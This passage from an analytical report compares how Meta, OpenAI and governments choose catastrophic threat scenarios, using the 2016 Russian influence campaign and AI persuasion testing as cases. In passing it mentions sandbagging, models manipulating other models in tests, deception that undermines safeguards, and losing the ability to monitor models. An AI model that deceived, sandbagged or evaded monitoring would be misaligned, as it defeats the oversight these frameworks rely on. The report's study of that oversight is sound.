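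The same choice left out people who spread falsehoods under their own names. It also did little to counter the leaked emails once journalists had them. Stamos argued in his 2018 column that blocking Russian propaganda would have meant banning stories from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

Weedon and colleagues estimated that the accounts they had linked to information operations produced less than 0.1 per cent of the total reach of civic content between September and December 2016. They did not name Russia as the sponsor, saying only that their data did not contradict the American intelligence agencies, and they did not mention paid advertising. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed about 3,000 advertisements from some 470 inauthentic accounts and pages. By November it estimated that 126 million people might have received content from an IRA page over two years.

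That number made headlines, but it gives little indication of how much each person saw. Stretch said the material made up 0.004 per cent of the about 33 trillion stories Americans saw in their News Feeds in the period. That is roughly ten items over the whole period for each of the 126 million people, while the average user saw some 220 stories a day. A small group may have seen far more than the average, and neither that average nor the 126 million figure shows whether anyone changed their mind.

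### Whose job it was

The American government did no better at spotting the IRA, although Russian reporters had been exposing its work for some time and both the *Guardian* and the *New York Times Magazine* had run long investigations in 2015. The intelligence agencies' main public assessment, in January 2017, mentioned the IRA only in passing. The FBI did examine social media for foreign influence in 2016, mostly through contractors. One contractor studied a network of 13 pro-Russian Twitter accounts with about 1.5 million followers in total. As far as the Senate Intelligence Committee could establish, nobody told Twitter about this work before the election. The committee was troubled that the FBI had apparently outsourced the work, which suggested that the bureau either lacked resources or did not think the subject merited a permanent team.

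In its third volume, published in February 2020, the committee found that the Obama administration had treated the cyber and geopolitical sides of the Russian campaign as separate issues, and that this may have kept officials from seeing the whole threat. It also described the administration as reluctant to issue loud public warnings, partly because officials feared undermining confidence in the vote and appearing to favour one candidate.

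Britain offers a clearer case of a recognised threat that no organisation took responsibility for. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which oversees the intelligence agencies, finished its report *Russia* in March 2019, and the government allowed its release in July 2020. The committee found that responsibility for protecting British democracy from hostile interference had become a "hot potato". The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was the lead department on disinformation but told the committee that its role was largely confined to broad policy. The Electoral Commission, which looked after the security of democratic processes, was a regulator with no means of investigating a foreign intelligence service. The intelligence agencies had the means but were extremely cautious about any role in elections. When the committee asked MI5, the domestic security service,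 for evidence about the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, MI5 initially sent six lines of text.

British officials knew what influence operations were. The committee cited credible published commentary that Russia had tried to influence the Scottish independence referendum in 2014, two years before the EU referendum. The threat went unexamined because no one took responsibility for it, not because officials failed to imagine it or decided that the harm was too small to matter. A threat can appear on several departments' lists and still go unexamined if each believes that another has the task. The committee recommended that MI5 take the operational lead. It also asked for a retrospective assessment of the EU referendum. The government declined to commission one, saying that it had seen no evidence of successful interference, but the committee's complaint was that nobody had looked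 for any.

The agencies were cautious for a respectable reason, the same distrust of official monitoring that helped to end the American Disinformation Governance Board. But a government that is worried about the agencies can write rules for them or give the task to another body instead of leaving it unassigned.

### Whether it changed minds

All this assumes that the harm was worth preventing, and the best evidence on the IRA's effect weighs against the view that it decided the election. That evidence comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2023), which matched the answers of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users, surveyed several times during 2016, to the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed.

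One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian accounts. Self-described strong Republicans saw about nine times as many posts from these accounts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with more than a hundred from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. An earlier study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's Impact on the Political Attitudes and Behaviors of American Twitter Users in Late 2017* (Bail and colleagues, 2020), followed 1,239 people for a month and also found no substantial effect of interacting with IRA accounts on six measures of attitudes and behaviour.

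The pattern of exposure may be more persuasive than the null result, because strong Republicans were mostly going to vote for Trump anyway. The null result is weak evidence against small effects. Trump won the presidency by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined 78,000 votes or so, out of nearly 14 million. The result would have been different if under 0.3 per cent of voters there had switched sides, and no survey of 1,500 people can detect a shift of that size. One per cent of the sample is also only about 15 people, so it reveals little about the heaviest consumers. The data therefore cannot rule out a small effect, which would have been enough in so close a race, but they are not evidence that the IRA tipped the election.

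Another objection, which Eady and colleagues raise themselves, is that they studied only Twitter. The IRA got far more engagement on Instagram, with 187 million interactions, and on Facebook, with about 76 million. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the IRA targeted no group more than African Americans, and half of its ten most popular Instagram accounts were aimed at them. The Twitter users exposed in the study were mainly Republicans, so it can't show whether such accounts discouraged some Black voters from turning out.

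Stamos argued in 2018 that press coverage of the hacked emails may have had much more impact than the trolls. In *Cyberwar* (2018), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, had argued at length that the leaks altered the news agenda and the debates in the last weeks of the campaign, and that this plausibly moved enough voters to matter. WikiLeaks began releasing Podesta's emails on 7 October 2016, for example, and two days later a moderator at the second presidential debate asked Clinton about a leaked remark on having a public and a private position. Jamieson's evidence is more circumstantial than that of Eady and colleagues, since nobody can observe the same campaign without the leaks. But the mechanism is stronger, because the messages reached tens of millions of viewers through broadcasters they already watched.

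Eady and colleagues also warned that the operation may have done damage that their survey could not capture. Years of argument about Russian interference gave Americans a reason to doubt the legitimacy of an election, and that doubt may have made later claims of fraud easier to accept. If so, the IRA gained from being exposed, and officials and journalists who exaggerated its power helped it. Weedon and colleagues listed sowing distrust in political institutions among the aims of such operations, and this one could have achieved that without changing any votes.

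This evidence justifies a low estimate of how much mass posting by strangers changes votes, but it is not a reason to leave the scenario out of a set. It applies to the methods of 2016, while trials of persuasion by AI systems test a different method, usually a conversation in which the system responds to what a person says.

### A catalogue of techniques

Security specialists eventually began to catalogue influence operations as they had long catalogued hacking. In 2019 a volunteer group that included SJ Terp and Pablo Breuer published AMITT, a list of disinformation tactics and techniques. They modelled it on ATT&CK, in which the American non-profit MITRE lists the steps that intruders take inside computer networks. AMITT later merged with a related scheme to become DISARM, which the DISARM Foundation maintains.

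DISARM divides an operation into planning, preparation, execution and assessment, and sorts techniques under sixteen tactics, such as developing narratives, establishing social assets, maximising exposure and driving offline activity. Each technique has a code, so an analyst could record the Houston protests as fake accounts, targeted advertising and event organising, and compare them with an operation in another country that used the same techniques. A companion catalogue lists possible countermeasures. The European Union's diplomatic service used DISARM to classify 100 incidents in its first report on foreign information manipulation, published in February 2023.

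A security team with such a list no longer has to invent the scenario, as Facebook's would have had to in 2016. But the entries come mostly from campaigns that somebody has already detected, so the list is a poor guide to methods that nobody has tried. Many of its techniques, such as dividing an audience into segments and testing messages, are also standard practice in lawful election campaigns, which is the same difficulty that Cybenko and colleagues had with advertising. Analysts can use DISARM to write the steps of an influence scenario, but it contains no estimates of likelihood or damage, the other two parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. They have to get those from studies like the one on Twitter.

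## Meta's catastrophic outcomes: choosing scenarios inside an accepted category

In 2016 Facebook's security staff had no scenario for the Internet Research Agency. Nine years later the company, by then called Meta, published the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), which listed the AI-assisted attacks the company most wanted to prevent and its criteria for choosing them. In April 2026 Meta replaced it with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Comparing the two shows how a developer picks particular attacks once it has accepted a category such as biological weapons.

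Meta first names a catastrophic outcome, then looks for threat scenarios that could produce it, and then asks what capabilities a model would need. Meta defended this order by arguing that capabilities change as the technology develops, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same.

### Four criteria for an outcome

A harm has to meet all four of Meta's criteria:

- Plausible. "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for the catastrophic outcome", including at least one scenario that testers can simulate.
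- Catastrophic. The effects must be "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible".
- Net new. Nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or for that cost, using existing tools.
- Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the effects at once, or the effects are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

These are close to the Frontier Model Forum's four features, and OpenAI later adapted them. Requiring a scenario that testers can simulate is stricter than requiring the Forum's "credible pathway". Touzet and colleagues drew a pathway from a language model to a destabilised election, but a laboratory can't easily simulate an electorate.

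In 2026 Meta changed the third criterion so that the comparison is with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Under the old wording, a chatbot already on the market could count as an existing tool, which left the comparison open to risk creep. The new wording prevents this, and should also make it easier to show that AI adds to the risk from influence operations.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a cognitive attack to meet. Meta acknowledged in 2026 that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and said that other safety and integrity processes deal with them. This would be a reason to leave out a slow campaign against public trust, and Meta does have staff who remove fake accounts. But none of the outcomes in either version concerns political persuasion, and Meta doesn't say that it considered and rejected one. It was more specific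 about nuclear weapons, which it left off the main list because attackers are held back more by a lack of materials than by a lack of the expert knowledge a model could supply.

### The outcomes on the list

The 2025 framework had six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in a joint chemical and biological domain ("CB"). All six remained in 2026, some with new wording.

| Outcome | 2025 | 2026 |
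|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Fully automated break-in at a company-sized network with best-practice protection | Cheaper or easier attack causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Automated discovery and use of such flaws in popular software, with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
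| Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through fraud, extortion and scams |
| CB 1 | Known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons spread to people with low or moderate skill | Essentially the same |
| CB 2 | High-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, spread to highly skilled people | The same, with chemical weapons added |
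| CB 3 | Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | The same |

The rewording of Cyber 1 changed the kind of target the scenario covers. In the 2025 version, the intruder had to compromise a fully patched network that required more than a password to log in. Few real intruders face such a target, so the scenario had the bias towards difficult attacks that Stamos had criticised. The 2026 version concerns a network with security typical of its kind.

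Meta also added a third domain, loss of control, with two outcomes: the company can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or can no longer monitor the model in operation. Here it departed from its own method by listing failures of the mechanisms that keep AI systems under control instead of the eventual catastrophes, because many of those may be unforeseeable. It assumed that catastrophic harm would eventually follow from these failures. In one scenario it is still developing, people gradually come to rely on AI so heavily that they lose the skill to supervise it.

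The same approach would work for an attack on public discourse. An analyst could name a failure, such as a health department that can no longer get residents to believe a true warning, without predicting the deaths that might result. Meta could answer that it can run experiments on its own monitoring systems but not on a city's trust in its officials. That is a fair reason to keep the outcome off the main list, but a weaker reason to keep it off Meta's separate list of "emerging" outcomes, which exists for harms nobody can yet test properly. In 2026 that list contained nuclear and radiological risks, machinery and drones under AI control, and further ways of losing control.

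### From an outcome to a test

In Cyber 1, for example, the outcome is a costly or deadly cyberattack. The scenario is an intrusion to get a ransom or steal a company's most valuable secrets, done much more cheaply or quickly than attackers could manage without frontier AI.

Meta next identifies the attacker's tasks, which are to get into the network, gain more privileges, move to other machines, find the valuable data and copy it out. Meta withholds the full steps because it is still working out how much it can safely publish. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to map such an attack stage by stage and find the points where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. Meta derives "enabling capabilities" from the tasks, which for this outcome include writing personalised phishing messages in bulk and running an intrusion without setting off alarms.

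Testers can't attack a real company, so they use substitutes, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls proxy tasks. Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The score is "pass@10", the probability of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If a model scores below 75 per cent in every category of challenge, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower" and stops testing.

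This trigger is sensitive. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, pass@10 equals 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches 75 per cent when p is only about 13 per cent. A model that solves such a challenge about one time in eight is therefore provisionally rated "high" and goes on to harder tests, which include networks of several machines with standard defences. One result that would confirm the rating is a model completing at least one realistic corporate network attack, within ten attempts, without triggering an alert.

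In 2025, a "high" rating meant that Meta would not release the model, and a "critical" rating meant that it would stop development. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which the glossary defined as a scenario that would not occur without that particular model. Under a literal reading, two companies with equally dangerous models could each argue that its own was not unique because the other's existed. In 2026, Meta made "substantially contribute" the main standard, so a model now reaches the upper levels more easily. But the consequences are milder, because Meta may proceed at either level once it has validated safeguards that bring the risk back down.

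Meta promised to justify each modification in its change log. The log lists the new standard and consequences without reasons, and it omits the rewording of the outcomes and of the "net new" criterion. Outsiders can find the rewording only by comparing the texts.

Cyber 3 concerns scams such as "pig butchering", in which a swindler spends weeks winning a victim's affection or trust before taking their savings. One of its enabling capabilities in 2026 is a model's ability to create and manage tens of thousands of realistic accounts across social media and financial platforms while evading detection. The Internet Research Agency needed the social media part of this capability for its 2016 influence operation, and paid employees to do the work by hand. Meta therefore proposes to test for much of what an influence operation requires, but only because the same capability can be used to steal money.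 Its list evidently doesn't exclude deception as such, since it includes deception that causes financial loss.

### How outside assessors rated the developers

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, which scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent.

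They assessed risk modelling, which traces how a risk turns into harm, as part of a wider dimension called risk identification, which also covers classifying known risks and searching for unknown ones. The median score for that dimension was 16 per cent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 47 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on searching for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks and define no process for detecting others. All twelve also scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

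Stelling and colleagues warn that they judged documents, which may not reflect what companies do, and that they looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality. A low score may therefore mean only that a company wrote little down. But the criticism about categories fits Meta's text fairly well. Since 2025, Meta has promised to hold periodic workshops with experts to identify new outcomes, but it has not described any outcome identified at one. Loss of control and nuclear risk, two of the 2026 additions, were already in other developers' frameworks. Meta still gives no figure for "significant financial loss".

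### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. In October 2026 the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School published one about a major terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explained it in an interview, Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

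The group counted an incident as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, figures it took from the definitions in certain frontier AI laws. Casper said the group set out to pick "one of the more dramatic scenarios" by which things could change, hoping to prevent it or at least improve the discussion afterwards. The group therefore chose the event first, as Meta does, and did not claim it was the most likely or most damaging thing AI could cause.

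Casper expected the attack to use one of the means that companies and government institutes already worry about, "mainly bio risk, chemical risk, and cyber risk", and said this was fairly easy to predict. He also expected it to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a poorly safeguarded closed one. His evidence is much better for cyberattacks than for chemical or biological ones. Recent models have proved very good at finding software flaws and at persistent attacks. For chemistry and biology there is less open research and no major incident so far, though he mentioned an attack in India whose perpetrators had consulted models about compounds such as ricin.

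The evaluators' focus on three fields is weak evidence that the attack will come from one of them. Evaluators chose those fields partly because they can simulate the attacks and count the victims, and a pre-mortem that starts from the same fields will tend to repeat their omissions. Casper's group had a practical reason to accept this, because officials can more easily act on a scenario that matches the legal definitions and existing tests. The definition also leaves out government influence operations against another country's voters, because they are not terrorism.

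### Guns, bombs and many small gains

Some ordinary kinds of terrorism are also left out. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Terrorist groups tend to stay with dependable methods because a failed innovation wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the organisation.

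An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) describes a hypothetical group of militants who use AI to translate material on a captured machine gun into Bambara, learn to maintain it, and then use it to seize better weapons. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports similar uses by real militants. It draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal and study failed attacks. None of these cases had reached the scale of a catastrophe. Each piece of help might look harmless, but together they make a violent organisation more effective.

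A bombing that killed 60 people would be a major event by the Belfer definition. Terrorists have long carried out such attacks without AI, so the bombing would probably fail Meta's "net new" test unless the attackers could not have done it without the model. Meta's closest scenario, which is on its emerging list, is a swarm of commercial drones that injures or kills people.

### Attacks that combine two categories

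Meta assigns every scenario to one domain and designs tests for each domain separately, but an attacker has no reason to stay within one. For example, someone who releases a pathogen could also spread forged health notices telling people to avoid the treatment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release exposes 10,000 people, half of whom would die without antibiotics, and that the drugs prevent nine in ten of those deaths among people who take them. If 90 per cent take the drugs, about 950 people die. If forged notices reduce that to 60 per cent, about 2,300 die. The same notices without a release might kill nobody. An analyst who scored the release and the notices as separate scenarios and added the results would miss more than half of the 2,300 deaths.

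Neither version of Meta's framework contains a published scenario of this kind, though a 2026 scenario under CB 1 is broad enough to include one. In that scenario, small groups acquire the ability to increase the impact of "otherwise low-impact attacks", and the enabling capabilities include knowledge of operational methods that would make an attack more damaging. False health advice is such a method, but Meta does not mention it, and the other capabilities listed are scientific. Because Meta withholds the detailed steps, an outsider can't tell whether its experts have considered it. The American planning scenarios of 2006 included mistrust during a pandemic but no enemy who caused it. Event 201, an exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran with partners in October 2019, made players deal with false information during a fictional coronavirus pandemic, but the virus had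 spread naturally from animals.

The best argument against adding a combined scenario is that it may be redundant. If Meta's safeguards stop a model from helping with the pathogen, there is no release for the false notices to make worse. This holds only when the attacker needs the model for the biology. A state laboratory, or a group that has stolen a pathogen, may need no scientific help and use AI only to write and spread the notices in a dozen languages. Meta's biological tests would then show nothing unusual, because the model would contribute only persuasion. The caution that CSIS describes suggests that few terrorist groups would attempt something so complicated. It is much less reassuring about states, which have specialists in both biology and persuasion and have lied about a disease before, as in the Soviet campaign about AIDS.

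## OpenAI's persuasion category, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI listed persuasion among its gravest risks in December 2023 and removed it in April 2025. It has published several reasons for the removal, whereas Meta has never published a reason for leaving political persuasion out of its framework. In May 2026, OpenAI included a closely related harm in a separate document that it wrote to comply with new laws.

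### The 2023 category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI described them as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe its staff could reasonably envision. Persuasion could be a tripwire without being a catastrophe itself, because the category included deception and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money, secrets or access), and a model that excelled at these could contribute to many kinds of disaster.

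OpenAI ranked persuasive ability by the human effort a model could replace. Strong persuasion is usually expensive because it takes something like a personal conversation or a polished podcast, but a model could produce any persuasive content up to its own level of ability at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model's output can match | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
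| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an average person | Like hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or fraud |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

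OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was Medium or lower in every category, and to stop developing any model that remained Critical. In one of the document's two worked examples, a new model reached High for persuasion. The company would hold it back until safeguards had reduced the risk to Medium, and would meanwhile protect it from theft by foreign disinformation groups.

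The step from Medium to High was very large. OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent", and no laboratory could recruit a few dozen of them as a comparison group, so it is hard to see what test result would have moved a model from Medium to High. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels were speculative.

OpenAI admitted that its list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It therefore gave the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, the job of looking for unlisted dangers, which it called "unknown unknowns". The team was to follow new research, watch for unexpected misuse and argue for new categories in a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. A sample scorecard included a row for unknown unknowns, rated "Low". No test could produce such a rating, because nobody can test for a harm before identifying it. The standing duty to search was more useful, since it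 gave particular employees a reason to point out a missing harm.

### Ratings from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

The 2023 document proposed persuasion tests and left blanks for the results. One would check whether a long relationship with a digital "friend" changed people's political views more than a relationship with a human did. Others would check whether OpenAI employees ran flawed code on ChatGPT's advice and whether a biology laboratory approved subtly dangerous research proposals. By April 2025, the company had published findings for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

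OpenAI publishes such findings in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a model. In the card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, it rated the model Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. Political articles by the model were no more persuasive overall than articles by people, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI also tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races. Recorded AI messages had 78 per cent of the effect of human recordings, and AI conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a person. Both effects had nearly disappeared a week later.

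In December 2024, OpenAI tested o1's persuasiveness with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human judges compared the model's replies with real replies from the forum and placed the model between the 80th and 90th percentile. In two other tests, one AI model tried to manipulate another into giving it money or saying a secret word. OpenAI rated o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion.

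A model that argues as well as a good forum contributor would be useful to a propagandist, but these tests were very different from an election. They did not involve fake accounts, targeting or repeated contact over weeks, and in two of them the target of the deception was another AI model. OpenAI seems to have been dissatisfied too. In February 2025 it decided not to offer the deep research model to outside developers through its API while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion, and within two months it had removed the category.

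### The five criteria of version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, is dated 15 April 2025. Its tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, of which measurability is the main addition to Meta's four:

- Plausible. There is an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible.
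- Measurable. OpenAI can create or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe. At least one plausible threat model in the area leads to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new. The test is Meta's, but OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021, without frontier AI, as the baseline.
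- Instantaneous or irremediable. As in Meta's framework, people feel the harm at once or nobody can remedy it.

Two examples show the effect of the wording. In one scenario, a novice with basic technical training uses a model to make and release a known pathogen. In the other, a foreign intelligence service uses a model to run thousands of fake accounts that hold personal conversations with undecided voters for three months before a close national election. The service's preferred candidate wins and would otherwise have lost.

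| Criterion | Novice with a pathogen | Campaign against an election |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes for a changed result, doubtful for mass death |
| Measurable | Yes, with laboratory questions as a substitute for the real task | Disputed |
| Severe | Yes, if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury | No, unless violence or economic collapse follows |
| Net new | Yes, if the novice would have failed with the tools of 2021 | Yes, on cost |
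| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Disputed |

The campaign fails mainly on the severity criterion, because a stolen election does not itself kill anyone. Violence may follow, as it did after Kenya's disputed presidential election in December 2007, when about 1,100 people died and about 3,500 were injured. If an AI campaign provoked violence on that scale, it would meet OpenAI's definition only if enough of the injuries were grave to bring the total of deaths and grave injuries into the thousands. The 2023 version gave no number, referring only to "the severe harm or death of many individuals", and OpenAI included persuasion under that definition.

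The number matters for the pathogen as well. The plague attack in the American planners' 2004 scenarios would be severe enough, but the anthrax in food would not. The biological category still qualifies, because it needs only one sufficiently deadly threat model. Persuasion could have qualified in the same way, since OpenAI described Critical persuasion in 2023 as a weapon for "controlling nation-states", which could surely kill thousands. OpenAI must have come to think either that such a model was implausible or that it would not cause severe harm, and it has not explained which.

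The financial threshold is no easier to apply. Elections change taxes and trade policy, so a different winner can cost an economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But the same winner might have cost as much after an honest vote, and economists could not separate the campaign's damage from the ordinary effects of an election. The main harm is that citizens lose their choice of government, which OpenAI's definition provides no way to measure.

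The 2021 baseline supports including the campaign, because a service that could hold millions of individual conversations for less than the Internet Research Agency cost to run would do something the tools of 2021 could not. The fixed date also guards against the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warned about, for the pathogen as much as for the campaign.

An influence campaign builds up slowly, but the election result takes effect at once. Sometimes there is a remedy. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok, and Romanians voted again the following May. This required early detection and a court able and willing to act. Doctors can also treat many victims of a known pathogen, but OpenAI does not regard that as a reason to exclude biological weapons.

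The biological and persuasion scenarios are most alike in how well they can be measured. OpenAI tests how well a model answers questions about five stages of making and using a pathogen, from the initial idea to release, and treats the answers as a proxy for whether the model could help a novice do it. Researchers can test persuasion more directly, by asking people for their views before and after a conversation. It is hard to infer a changed result from a few changed opinions, but it is also hard to infer an outbreak from correct answers about laboratory technique. OpenAI does have one good argument for treating the two scenarios differently. A lack of expertise plausibly stops most novices, so tests of expertise measure the right thing, whereas influence operations may depend more on reaching readers than on writing well.

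### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI explained the removal in a single paragraph. It said it already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigates misuse, including influence operations. It believes that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples were its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops technical labels showing where media came from, and its support for state laws on such labels. Finally, it said the framework concerned a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks did not meet the criteria.

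The ban on political manipulation is a weak reason to stop testing. OpenAI also forbids people to make weapons with its products, but it still measures how much its models would help someone do so. Labels on media are useful against a forged recording of a candidate, but much less so against polite arguments texted by an invented neighbour.

The argument about societal solutions is stronger. A company cannot do much about the distrust that makes a population easy to deceive, or about a social network that fails to remove fake accounts. Influence operations also take time and leave traces, so a company may be able to shut one down halfway, whereas nobody can recall a released pathogen. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that an AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune also thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service,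 since it is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

None of this explains why OpenAI did not move persuasion to its new "research categories". These cover capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm", and OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for them. It put nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Persuasion already had several published ratings and clearly needed better tests.

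Parts of the old category survived inside other research categories. "Long-range autonomy" includes the social engineering a model might need to carry out a cyberattack without human direction, and "undermining safeguards" includes deception. OpenAI therefore still has a reason to study whether a model can persuade an engineer to hand over a password, but it has no equivalent commitment to study mass political persuasion, such as convincing a million voters to stay at home.

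Under the 2023 rules, whoever proposed such a change was supposed to write a case summarizing the evidence for and against it, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff. If anyone wrote that summary for the persuasion category, OpenAI did not include it in the published framework.

### The critics' replies

Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its usage rules, and that the persuasive power of AI in politics was "still a contested issue". Others were more critical of the change. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion might be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI or people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an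 organisation that detects political deepfakes, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them. OpenAI's ratings fit this description only loosely. They had stayed at Medium since GPT-4o, and Medium never prevented a release, so OpenAI did not need to remove the category to keep selling its models. The restriction on deep research is the exception, and it gives some support to Bogen's concern.

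Other critics objected to the idea that persuasion is a problem society can correct. Journalists can expose ordinary propaganda, and voters can learn to recognise it. But a model at the old Critical level could persuade almost anyone, including the officials and employees whose job was to stop it, and they might then see nothing to correct. That would make the harm irremediable, which OpenAI's paragraph did not consider. Nobody has shown that such a model exists, and OpenAI's tests suggested that none was close in early 2025. But OpenAI says it aims to prepare for dangerous capabilities before they arrive, and its framework includes self-improvement for that reason.

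The same critics noticed that version 2 had dropped the work on unknown unknowns. In it, OpenAI promises to review its tracked categories periodically, or when it "learns significant new information", which in effect means adding a threat once somebody has recognised it. The critics replied that this cannot protect anyone from a threat that nobody has recognised yet. They are right, but neither could the 2023 process, since staff also had to identify a harm before they could test for it. OpenAI did give up a regular search by a named team, which might have identified threats sooner. In 2025 it added new research categories, including "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. Whether the search for unknown unknowns produced any of them is not public.

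### A category without tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI defines to include influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. The imagined campaign against an election fits that definition.

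The severity threshold is also much lower than in version 2. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The violence in Kenya would have exceeded this many times over. "Single incident" describes a riot better than a three-month campaign, but OpenAI lists manipulation as a separate risk, so nobody has to prove that a campaign would cause a riot.

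For the other three categories, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets out three tiers of capability with examples. In the second cyber tier, for instance, a model gives small organisations a substantial advantage by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It also thinks monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release.

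OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though the science was immature. It describes most of those tiers as exploratory too, and warns that they may change substantially. It could have written provisional tiers for manipulation on the same terms, perhaps by adapting the four levels from 2023. Without them, OpenAI has no published point at which the risk from manipulation becomes unacceptable. It says that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk, but it has no tiers for manipulation.

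Through monitoring, investigators can see how people actually use a model, including tricks that no tester thought of, and can close the accounts responsible. But monitoring works only on OpenAI's own services, and only after a campaign has begun. Suppose the intelligence service's accounts hold 200,000 conversations a day and OpenAI discovers them after five days. By then the model has had a million conversations with voters. Investigators can count those conversations, but to estimate how many votes they changed, OpenAI would need to know how persuasive the model is in a typical conversation, which a test before release could have measured.

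OpenAI committed to assess this framework at least once a year and to publish a justification for every material change within 30 days. If it adds tiers for manipulation or drops the category again, outsiders should at least learn why.

### After the Hugging Face incident

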